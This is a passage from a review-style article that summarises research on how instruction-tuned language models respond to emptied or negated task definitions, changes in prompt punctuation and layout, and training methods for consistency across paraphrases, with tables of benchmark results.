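The tuned model was no better than the baseline with one training item per task but about 9 points better with 200, so the low-data setting exaggerates the finding. Even with 200, choosing at random from the permitted answers would account for about three quarters of the improvement over the untuned model.

Learning the format is part of following an instruction, since a user who asks for "1" or "0" may have no use for any other answer. But a model that gets the format wrong may still be able to do the task. Kung and Peng found that T0 gave a permitted answer on only 65 per cent of Super-NaturalInstructions' classification items and was right on 34 per cent. When they restricted its output to the permitted answers, it was right on 51 per cent. A small Tk-Instruct model trained on ten items per task scored 47 per cent under the same restriction.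 Much of T0's poor result on this collection therefore came from the form of its answers rather than an inability to do the tasks.

### Which parts of a definition a model uses

A list of answers is only one part of a definition. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, divided the text of every English definition in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input, the action to perform, the list of labels, and the meaning of each label. They deleted one or more kinds at a time, retrained the models, and tested them on 76 tasks set aside for the purpose. All the prompts again included two demonstrations. These are the ROUGE-L scores for two sizes of T5:

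| Definition | Share of text left | 770 million parameters, all tasks | 3 billion, all tasks | 3 billion, classification | 3 billion, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 47.6 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Without secondary details | 56% | 48.0 | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 67% | 50.0 | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without the list of labels | 92% | 45.0 | 46.3 | 60.5 | 36.1 |
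| Without the meanings of the labels | 89% | 46.9 | 47.3 | 61.3 | 37.0 |
| Without either | 80% | 43.6 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| None | 0% | 43.6 | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Words in random order | 100% | 45.3 | 48.6 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| Only the type of task, its subject area and the labels | not given | 46.8 | 53.2 | 73.4 | 39.2 |

Deleting all information about the labels hurt performance as much as deleting the whole definition, even though 80 per cent of the text remained. To explain this, Yin and colleagues compared test tasks whose labels had appeared in training with those whose labels were new. For familiar labels, deleting the list of labels made no difference, but deleting their meanings lowered classification scores by 13.2 points. For new labels, deleting the list lowered scores by 15.9 points and deleting the meanings lowered them by 6.1.

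A model can hardly give an unfamiliar label if nothing in the prompt shows which labels exist. A familiar label causes a different problem, because its meaning varies between tasks. "Yes" may mean that a sentence is grammatical in one task and that a passage answers a question in another, and the definition specifies which meaning applies. The loss of 13 points is therefore evidence that the models used part of the definitions' meaning.

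Yin and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the input are unnecessary, but their results support this only for the smaller T5, which scored higher without them. The larger one lost 2 points overall and almost 6 on classification when they were removed, so it was evidently using them. Model size may also explain why Kung and Peng saw so little effect from removing the meanings of labels. In Yin and colleagues' tests, that removal lowered the classification score of the 770-million-parameter T5 by 2.8 points and that of the 3-billion-parameter T5 by 9.5.

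Deleting the label information also lowered the larger model's scores on writing tasks by more than 5 points, although those tasks have no labels. Yin and colleagues couldn't explain this. Perhaps a model learns to rely less on definitions in general when most of the ones it trains on lack their most useful part.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues shortened the definitions after tuning, removing a phrase whenever doing so did not lower the model's score on 100 labelled items from the task. The 3-billion-parameter model's definitions shrank to 41 per cent of their length, and its score on other items from the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. Because labelled items guided the deletions, this was partly a search for a better prompt, and the rise doesn't prove that the deleted words were useless. For the three models they tested, 80 per cent of the label meanings remained, but only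 about a third of the main descriptions of the input did.

Model size alone doesn't determine how much a model loses when definitions are simplified. When Kung and Peng repeated their test on LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, simplified definitions in training and testing lowered its scores by only about 3 points on both classification and writing. Alpaca, tested without further tuning, lost 3.4 points on classification but 9.6 on writing when given simplified definitions. Alpaca's varied training requests may have taught it to make more use of written instructions.

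### Contradictory and negated requests on newer models

The finding only partly holds for newer models. Large models usually follow a clear instruction to do something unusual, but they still often miss a small change to a familiar request. None of the tests below involved retraining a recent model on emptied definitions, so they are more relevant to Webson and Pavlick's result than to Kung and Peng's.

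In 2023, even the best models had trouble following instructions that contradicted the usual meanings of labels. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, told models to use different labels on nine classification datasets. With meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", ChatGPT and GPT-4 did almost as well as with ordinary ones. With reversed labels, such as "negative" for a favourable review, Flan-T5 scored well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which means it mostly kept to the usual labels. GPT-4 did no better than guessing when the researchers swapped the datasets' own label names.

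*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, includes requests for deliberately wrong answers. On the English versions of these requests, o3-mini scored 94 per cent, Claude 4 Opus with extended reasoning 90, GPT-5 75, GPT-4.1 31 and DeepSeek-V3.1 zero. Reasoning before answering seems to help. The reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 58 and the ordinary version 22. A low score doesn't prove that a model misread the request, because developers train models to be accurate, and a model may understand a request for a wrong answer but not comply.

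In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) told models to pick the most incorrect answer on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found that the effect differed greatly between model sizes. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is normally right over 90 per cent of the time, was wrong on 92 per cent of the questions. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model was wrong on 58 per cent, but it normally gets about half of them wrong.

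They also used labelled examples to search for irrelevant prompts that would raise accuracy. With these prompts, the Qwen model averaged 73.2 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0 for prompts that another program had optimised for each benchmark. So irrelevant text still does little harm and can even help. But each benchmark question already states the task, so the prompt didn't need to, and near-gibberish worked just as well on one benchmark. These results look more like the crowdworkers' results than like evidence that the model disregards instructions.

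Small changes of meaning are a harder test. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered 50 programming problems from LeetCode and gave them to versions of GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. When they reversed a key word, for example by changing "max" to "min", 46 per cent of the programs still passed the tests for the original problem. The other 54 per cent did not necessarily solve the new problem, since 8 to 15 per cent of programs failed even when the problem was unchanged. The reasoning models were no more sensitive to the change.

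As Ismailov and Asanova deleted more and more of the description but kept the function name, models still solved about 85 per cent of the original problems. The models may have known many of these problems from training, and the function name often revealed the task. This is useful when a user leaves something out, but it also means that a correct program is poor evidence that the model used the description.

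The most recent test, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026), asked models negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" It counted only cases in which the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48 per cent of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60 per cent. In the rest, the models repeated their original answer, which the negation had made wrong. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

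A model might treat the "not" as a mistake, since people rarely ask for a city that isn't a capital. A negated question also differs from a negated task definition. But Yoon and colleagues found signs of a more general weakness in the open models they examined. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation. Inside the models, negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a favoured alternative, and the models failed when the original answer was weakened too little. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a similar gap in six pretrained models, which reacted to negation in more than 95 per cent of cases but were much less accurate on negated prompts than on positive ones.

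## Changes of punctuation and layout

A prompt's layout includes its separators, capitals, spacing and line breaks, and the way it numbers any options. Changing the layout doesn't change the instruction's words or the correct answer, so it tests whether a model's answers stay the same when they should, unlike misleading instructions, which should change the answers.

One task in Super-NaturalInstructions is to classify a passage that conveys a stereotype, or the reverse of one, as being about gender, profession, race or religion. The table shows one item from this task in three layouts, with ↵ marking each line break. The same task definition comes before the item in all three, and the correct output is "Race".

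| Layout | Prompt |
|---|---|
| With colons | passage:The japanese girl had black hair. ↵ answer: |
| Without colons | passage The japanese girl had black hair. ↵ answer |
| Capitals and extra line breaks | PASSAGE ↵ The japanese girl had black hair. ↵ ANSWER ↵ |

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested the first two layouts on Llama-2-7B with one demonstration. Accuracy over the whole task was 4.3 per cent with the colons and 82.6 per cent without them. They compared the probabilities of the four permitted answers, so badly formatted answers can't explain the gap. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so with the colons the model must have consistently ranked wrong answers first. When the researchers instead scored the text the model wrote, the layout with colons did better, at 61.2 per cent against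 33.2 per cent without them.

### A grammar of layouts

To avoid choosing layouts by hand, Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates them. Its basic unit is a field:

field = f(d) s {text}

Here d is a descriptor such as "Passage", f sets its capitalization, and s is a separator such as a colon and a space. The spacing c joins the fields of a prompt and may be a line break, a comma or a pair of vertical bars. Lists of options also need a numbering style (such as A, 1 or I) and a wrapper, such as round or square brackets.

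Two layouts count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any references to them in the instruction change too, so the prompt still makes sense. Other rules exclude unnatural combinations, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields share a line.

The grammar produces far too many layouts to test them all. Even 320 layouts, with 1,000 items each, would require 320,000 answers per task. Sclar and colleagues therefore built FormatSpread, a search procedure that estimates the gap between the best and worst layouts from fewer answers. It uses Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

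1. Give each layout a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, centred on the accuracy of the task's original layout.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Test the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then use the other half to find the worst layout in the same way.

For example, a layout might start with a Beta(5, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5. If the model gets 16 of the next 20 items right, the distribution becomes Beta(21, 9), with a mean of 0.7. Promising layouts get more tests, but an untested layout has a wide distribution and will sometimes produce the highest draw. With 51,200 answers, the estimated gap was within 1 point of the true one, compared with 4 points when every layout got an equal share.

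### The gaps that tuning and size left

Sclar and colleagues chose 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, all with a limited set of answers. They tested each with ten random layouts and either one or five demonstrations, which had the same layout as the new item. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had gaps of at least 15 points in every test of Llama-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the largest gap was 76 points. Ten layouts give only a lower bound on the gap, and doubling the number would be expected to widen it by 5 points or more on about 17 per cent of tasks.

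They conclude that instruction tuning, larger models and more demonstrations all fail to remove the sensitivity. The evidence on instruction tuning is the most limited, since the only direct comparison is between Falcon-7B and its tuned version. Both had large gaps in performance between layouts. A layout that beat another before tuning still beat it afterwards in only 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. Tuning therefore changed which layouts worked best, but performance still depended on layout.

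For two larger models, the researchers used FormatSpread with 320 layouts. Llama-2-70B, which is not instruction-tuned, had a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 with one demonstration. With five, the maximum was still 84.1. GPT-3.5, which is instruction-tuned, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. It had to write its answers, which had widened the gaps for the smaller models, so its lower median is good evidence that it was less sensitive to layout. But the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to instruction tuning.

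Changing a single element, such as one kind of separator, moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11 per cent of cases. On one task, renumbering two sentences from I and II to A and B raised accuracy from 36.0 to 61.4 per cent. On another, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4 to 71.4 per cent. The separator after a descriptor and the numbering style had the most consistent effects, but few choices were reliably good. When the researchers made two changes one after the other, both moved accuracy in the same direction in about a third of cases, as would happen if the scores before, between and after the changes were in random order. A developer therefore can't count on finding a good layout by making one improvement at a time.

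Sclar and colleagues also examined the activations in Llama-2-7B's last layer just before it answered. A simple classifier using these activations identified which of ten layouts a prompt had with at least 98 per cent accuracy on every task. They suggest that a layout transforms the model's output probabilities. That would fit the result on the stereotype task, where removing two colons changed the answers to most items.

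Models released in 2024 could still be very sensitive to layout. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters between demonstrations and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst characters was 18 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 23 for a Qwen model and 29 for a Gemma model, all instruction-tuned. GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@" and 33.0 with "?", but only one other character, the colon, took it below 60, so that gap overstates its usual sensitivity.

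Su and colleagues say that size did not help, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a 40-point gap on a test of common sense, compared with 29 for the smaller model. But its gaps were slightly smaller on the other two benchmarks. Stating in the prompt which character separated the examples helped more, raising the Qwen model's average on MMLU from 49.7 to 63.9. Much of the difficulty may therefore have been in telling where one example ended and the next began.

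Ordinary formatting changes can have small effects. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that changing the option labels from letters to numbers, or adding parentheses, altered the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than 2 points. Tokenizing the space before the answer letter together with the letter, rather than separately, made a difference of up to 2.5 points. A letter with a space attached is a different token from the letter alone, which is one reason barely noticeable spacing can affect a model's answer.

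### Comparing the remedies

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several ways of reducing this sensitivity. They used 52 of Sclar and colleagues' 53 tasks, leaving out one that had labelling errors. They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two demonstrations.

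Batch Calibration corrects a model's preference for particular labels. For each label y, it subtracts the average log-probability of that label over a batch of B items:

score(y, xᵢ) = log p(y | xᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log p(y | xⱼ)

Suppose a layout makes "yes" too probable, with average log-probabilities of −0.3 for "yes" and −1.5 for "no". On one item the model gives "yes" −0.6 and "no" −0.8, so it answers "yes". Subtracting the averages gives corrected scores of −0.3 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", which changes the answer to "no". The method needs no labelled data and almost no extra computation, but it works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers.

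Template Ensembles average each label's probability over several layouts, in this case five, and choose the label with the highest average. Sensitivity-Aware Decoding replaces 15 per cent of the prompt's tokens with random ones several times and penalises answers whose probability varies a lot:

score(y) = 0.7 p(y | x) − 0.3 s

where s is the variance over the altered prompts. Both methods require several runs of the model for each answer.

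The other approach was to train on varied layouts. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small number of added parameters. They took up to 1,000 non-test examples from each of the 52 tasks and included each example in several layouts.

The table ranks the methods by Matthews correlation, a measure of correctness that accounts for unequal class sizes. The ranks are averages over models and tasks, and 1 is best. In the unbalanced test, 90 per cent of the items had the same correct label.

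| Method | Ordinary test | Unbalanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations only | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Template Ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-Aware Decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| LoRA on varied layouts | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Batch Calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and, in six of them, significantly reduced the gap between the best and worst of ten layouts. Since it only adjusts the balance between labels, this suggests that much of the harm from a bad layout is a shift towards certain answers, not a failure to process the item. The same adjustment made it do badly on the unbalanced test. If nine in ten correct answers are "no", a model should favour "no", and the correction removes some of that preference.

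Template Ensembles reduced the gap on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout can outweigh several good ones in an average. Suppose there are two possible answers, and four layouts give the right one a probability of 0.6 while the fifth gives it 0.05. The average is 0.49, so the ensemble chooses the wrong answer even though four of the five layouts favored the right one.

LoRA produced by far the highest accuracy, as expected, since it was the only method in the table that learned from labelled examples of the tasks. But it significantly reduced the gap on only one model. The gap grew on another and did not change significantly on the other six.

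These comparisons used the probabilities of the permitted answers. When the models wrote out their answers instead, all eight models' results varied more with layout. The standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B rose from 1.5 points to 16. Some of that increase may come from answers the scoring program couldn't match, a problem that *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found in tests of four tuned models.

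A developer can also vary the layouts inside the prompt. In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) gave each of five demonstrations a different layout and told the model to rewrite each one in another. On 16 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, this often narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, but sometimes widened it. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy on one task went from a range of 25–52 per cent to 46–54 per cent. On another, it went from 14–23 per cent to 71–80 per cent, which is much higher but with almost the same gap. The instruction to rewrite the examples may account for part of these gains.

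### Layouts outside the training set

In their main experiment, Seleznyov and colleagues drew the training and test layouts from the same pool. They then tested LoRA on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model might have seen capitals with a colon and lower case with a dash, but not capitals with a dash. Neither accuracy nor the gap changed much.

This isn't evidence that robustness carries over to new layouts. As Seleznyov and colleagues point out, training on varied layouts hadn't consistently improved robustness even without the new combinations, so there was little benefit to lose. The test also included no new separators or numbering styles, only new combinations of familiar ones.

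Another experiment varied the layouts in the same way but took the training examples from a different dataset of about 50,000 short questions and answers. Accuracy fell below that of the untrained models with two demonstrations. LoRA's high accuracy therefore depended heavily on training with the tasks used in the test, and a developer of a general-purpose model can't assume that training will cover the tasks the model is later given.

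The comparison also lacks a control that matters for the argument about templates, namely tuning on a single layout. Seleznyov and colleagues compared tuning on varied layouts only with no further tuning. If single-layout tuning would have widened the gap, variety helped even though the gap stayed the same. Their models had already been instruction-tuned, presumably on many layouts, so a little more variety may have made little difference.

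Experiments with a closer comparison give more support to training on varied prompts. Sadrieh and Štefánik started from pretrained models and compared training on one template with training on many. Using many templates greatly improved the smaller models' worst scores on new tasks. But their templates differed in wording and structure, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues changed only small details such as separators. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) covers a narrower task, identifying what kind of data a table column contains. Tuning on several versions of the prompt made performance substantially more stable across versions.

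The number of training formats may matter too. *Flip-Flop Consistency* tested a method that trains a model to give the same answer across prompt formats. On two of the three rounds of the entailment dataset ANLI, training on ten formats instead of five improved both performance and consistency on five held-out formats. On the third round, the results got slightly worse. Because the method directly rewards consistency, these gains don't show whether more formats would help in ordinary instruction tuning.

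Su and colleagues varied the layout during ordinary tuning by replacing a line break in the chat template with random characters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way on a public instruction dataset and found no consistent benefit. However, the model tuned without this variation was already hardly sensitive to the choice of separator, scoring between 57.0 and 58.1 on MMLU across the 30 separators tested. The model tuned with random characters scored between 54.3 and 56.5. Su and colleagues suspect that the training failed to help because the dataset contained no prompts with demonstrations, which are where the separators appeared in the test.

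There is clearer evidence for training on varied answer formats. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) trained models on the same questions in several formats, including multiple choice and open questions. The models became more consistent, and extra multiple-choice training alone could not explain the gain. Even the larger models still answered many questions correctly in some formats but not others.

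Developers continue to vary layouts in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, was trained on reasoning tasks that combined 30 system prompts with three answer formats. For tool-use tasks, its developers randomised the tool names, the wording and layout of the instruction, and the way to submit an answer. They expect this to make the models less sensitive to such details. Unlike a change of punctuation, renaming a tool also changes the correct output, as renaming the moves did in the Sokoban experiment.

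### Larger models and majority votes

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were among the strongest models of early 2025, on ten of the tasks. They couldn't use Batch Calibration or average the probabilities over layouts because they didn't have access to the models' full probabilities. Instead, they took a majority vote over the answers from several layouts. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap in points, both averaged over the tasks.

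| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Accuracy with voting | Gap with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1 was only 2 points more accurate than the small Qwen model, but its gap was a sixth as large, so its stability can't be a result of getting nearly everything right. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale, but the larger models were also trained differently, and Su and colleagues found little benefit from size within the Llama family.

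The gap still reached 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks, which is larger than the averages. Voting reduced the gap in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44 per cent in nine of them. Unlike averaging, voting didn't lower accuracy, because a layout that leads the model to a very confident wrong answer still gets only one vote.

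## Training models to give the same answer to paraphrases

When a model trains on several templates, the loss scores its answer to each wording separately and never compares the answers with one another. Consistency training adds a penalty that does compare them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general form, which for two wordings t₁ and t₂ of an item x is:

penalty = the average of d(f(t₁(x)), f(t₂(x)))

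Here f is whatever should stay constant, such as the model's probabilities for its answer or its internal activations, and d measures the distance between two values of f. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so developers can also use it on unlabelled data. *Position* (2026), which argues for making consistency a training goal, applies the same idea to prompts that differ only in the user's apparent race, gender or social class.

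Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes". One model gives it a probability of 0.9 under the first wording and 0.5 under the second, while a second model gives it 0.67 under both. Both models have an average ordinary loss of 0.40. A penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, is about 0.10 for the first model and zero for the second.

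With labelled data, a model that is certain of the right answer under every wording has zero ordinary loss and zero penalty, so adding the penalty doesn't change the ideal solution on the training set. The penalty is therefore worthwhile only if the resulting model performs better on new wordings or new tasks.

Without labels, a model can satisfy the penalty by giving the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this in a model that answers questions about medical images. After training on the penalty alone, the model answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers fixed this by adding the ordinary loss on the correct answer, which Sun and colleagues had also kept when they trained their soft prompt.

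### Pulling equivalent prompts together

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compared activations instead of answers. They took about 52,000 examples from 25 FLAN datasets and paired each with a copy that had the same input and answer but a different one of FLAN's templates. They then gave Alpaca further training on these pairs with a method they call CoIN. Its contrastive loss for one example is:

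L_ctr = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

- h is the model's activation vector at the last token of the whole example, including the answer.
- h⁺ is the same vector for the copy with the other template.
- hⱼ⁻ is the vector for the j-th negative example, which should be far from h.
- sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors.
- τ is a temperature, set to 0.05, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity.

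With one negative example, the loss is 0.13 if h has a similarity of 0.8 to the copy and 0.7 to the negative. The loss rises to 2.13 if the similarity to the negative is 0.9.

Examples from other tasks made poor negatives because the model already represented them very differently, so the loss fell quickly and robustness hardly improved. Yan and colleagues therefore used hard negatives, which have the same instruction as the original but a different input and answer. If the answer for the original pair of sentences is "yes", the negative might be another pair with the same question but the answer "no". This discourages the model from producing similar activations just because the instructions are similar.

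The full loss adds the ordinary one, L_ent:

L = L_ent + w L_ctr, where w = min(λ, L_ent / L_ctr)

The weight w scales the contrastive loss to the size of the ordinary loss, up to a limit λ of 1,000. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but Yan and colleagues describe λ as an upper bound.)

They tested the model on ten datasets from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, using instructions from the PromptBench benchmark. Training had included the tasks but not these instructions. There were six instructions per dataset for each type of change. The paraphrases imitate how speakers of six other languages might phrase the request. The table shows average accuracy.

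| Instructions | Alpaca | Further tuning, ordinary loss | CoIN | Gain from the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Misspelled words | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 |
| Words replaced with similar ones | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Random characters added at the end | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrases | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points, although these figures average 2.9. The gain was smallest on paraphrases, the only kind of change the model had trained on. In a plot of the activations for one dataset, CoIN brought prompts with typos or replaced words close to the clean prompts, while paraphrases stayed relatively far away.

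The comparison is fair because the middle model trained on the same examples and templates for the same number of steps, so the last column measures the effect of the contrastive loss and not the extra wordings. The test instructions came from a different source than the training templates, and accuracy on unchanged instructions rose too. But the gain varied by task. It was 5.4 points on paraphrase identification and 6.3 on judging grammar, compared with less than 2 on sentiment and entailment. Since the tasks were familiar to the model, the test can't show whether the benefit carries over to new ones.

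### The same penalties on new tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik tested this by training their four pretrained models with CoIN and with PPCL, an earlier method that penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's output probabilities under two wordings. Both methods need templates with the same answer wording, so the best control is ordinary training on only those templates. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on unseen tasks, first the average over wordings and then the score under the worst wording.

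| Training | Qwen, 0.6 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Qwen, 8 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same templates, no penalty | 54.9 / 41.6 | 53.1 / 31.1 | 66.3 / 47.7 | 63.4 / 47.3 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 36.8 | 53.1 / 31.6 | 65.9 / 48.0 | 64.9 / 47.0 |
| CoIN | 52.9 / 39.2 | 51.1 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 48.0 | 64.3 / 53.0 |

Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that neither method reliably improves on simply varying the templates, which they advise developers to try first. In their tests, CoIN did worse than the control on both small models but better on both large ones, raising the larger Llama's worst score by 5.7 points. Alpaca, which Yan and colleagues used, is closer in size to the large models, so the two sets of results may not conflict. Sadrieh and Štefánik took CoIN's settings from the original paper without tuning them, and they acknowledge that tuning might narrow the gaps.

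The researchers examined the activations to find out why CoIN helped so little. At the last token of the answer, where training applies the contrastive loss, CoIN separated equivalent from different examples far better than any other method. It scored 0.74 to 0.79, while no other method scored above 0.06. At the last token of the prompt, its advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models and disappeared on the Llama models. CoIN's hard negatives always have a different answer, so a model can distinguish them from equivalent examples by the answer it has just read. That doesn't help when the model has only the prompt and has to produce the answer itself.

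PPCL had a different problem, which was that its penalty had little divergence left to remove. On the training tasks, ordinary training on many templates already reduced the divergence between wordings to between a half and a fifth of its level after single-template training. PPCL's best result was lower than the next method's by a factor of only 1.19. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), adding a consistency penalty to a small classifier of user requests lowered both accuracy and consistency by less than a point on one dataset. The paper similarly suggests that ordinary training had already grouped examples of the same class.

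Closer agreement between wordings doesn't necessarily mean better answers. On unseen tasks, the smallest Llama model's output probabilities varied less between wordings after single-template training than after any of the multi-template methods, but its score under the worst wording was at least 9 points lower.

### Using the majority answer as a label

*Flip-Flop Consistency* describes a training method whose loss doesn't require correct answers. The model answers each item under every available P3 template. If more than half the templates produce the same answer, that answer becomes the label for all of them; otherwise, the item is skipped. A second loss pulls the model's probabilities under dissenting or uncertain templates towards those under the templates that most confidently support the majority answer.

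The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 11 datasets. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer to an item. The table shows the average change from the untrained model, in points.

| Training | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise penalty (swarm distillation) | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Majority label only | +11.7 | +8.4 |
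| Majority label and second loss | +11.6 | +8.9 |

The majority label accounts for nearly all the improvement. Swarm distillation, an earlier method that trains a model to give matching answers under each pair of templates, whether or not they are right, didn't even increase agreement.

This works only when the majority is usually right. On WiC, where the model did badly from the start, the full method raised agreement from 85.0 to 87.0 while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

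The main experiment used the same templates in training and testing, but the researchers also tested each of eight trained models on the ten other datasets. F1 rose in 74 of these 80 cases and agreement in 64, by averages of 7.6 and 7.5 points. These are good results for new tasks with their own templates. But the researchers didn't compare them with ordinary tuning on correct labels, so the results don't show that training for consistency was better than simply training on the source datasets. The researchers also used labelled items to choose which version of each model to keep.

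### Training on damaged instructions

A model can also train on prompts that are worse than any paraphrase. The main experiment in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* used about 123,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, Dolly and a version of Alpaca's data with answers by GPT-4. The researchers damaged none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions, leaving the inputs and answers intact. They divided the damage equally among six kinds:

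- deleting stop words
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words
- replacing a quarter of the words with BERT's predictions
- inserting new words predicted by BERT
- misspelling a quarter of the words

Training used only the ordinary loss, with no penalty for disagreement. The table shows models tuned entirely on intact instructions first, then models tuned entirely on damaged ones. All the test prompts contained demonstrations, and those for BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) also asked for reasoning.

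| Model | Test instructions | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | Intact | 74.3 / 74.3 | 66.8 / 66.6 | 80.6 / 80.0 |
| | Damaged | 68.9 / 69.2 | 50.6 / 53.8 | 44.6 / 45.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Intact | 65.8 / 66.0 | 63.0 / 66.2 | 58.4 / 58.4 |
| | Damaged | 60.7 / 61.2 | 56.5 / 56.8 | 28.1 / 27.8 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Intact | 78.1 / 78.6 | 81.8 / 81.7 | 82.3 / 82.0 |
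| | Damaged | 71.4 / 72.8 | 70.1 / 70.8 | 47.5 / 48.8 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | Intact | 85.8 / 85.8 | 83.8 / 83.6 | 90.0 / 90.2 |
| | Damaged | 80.5 / 80.6 | 70.8 / 70.8 | 55.0 / 55.9 |

Training on damaged instructions usually helped a little with damaged test prompts and did almost no harm with intact ones. Most gains were under 1.5 points, whereas damaging the test prompts lowered scores by 5 to 36 points. The smaller Qwen model gained the most, on BIG-Bench Hard. Tuning on intact instructions lowered its score on damaged prompts from 54.9 to 50.6, but tuning with half the instructions damaged left it at 54.8. When the prompts didn't ask for reasoning, however, the same model did slightly better after training on intact instructions, scoring 43.2 against 42.1.

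The other large gain, for the smaller Llama model on intact BIG-Bench Hard prompts, is less convincing. The model scored 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 when a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the training instructions were damaged. If the damage caused the gain, the scores would probably track the amount of damage more closely.

Some of the GSM8K results are also hard to believe. The smaller Qwen model tuned on intact instructions scored 80.6 on intact prompts but only 12.6 when a quarter of the prompts were damaged. It scored 24.5, 34.6 and 44.6 when half, three quarters and all of them were damaged. These last four scores are roughly proportional to the share of damaged prompts, as they would be if every intact prompt in a mixed test counted as wrong. All four models show this pattern, so it probably comes from the way the mixed tests were built or scored.

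The researchers damaged the test prompts by the same six methods as the training prompts, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of noise. They also did not compare damaged prompts with clean paraphrases, so it is unclear whether training on damaged prompts helps more than training on ordinary rewordings. A damaged instruction may also no longer describe the task. In one of their examples, "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" became a question about the "following" order, and the model got it wrong. Training a model to give the original answer anyway could make it less responsive to deliberate changes in a request.

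### Paraphrased questions

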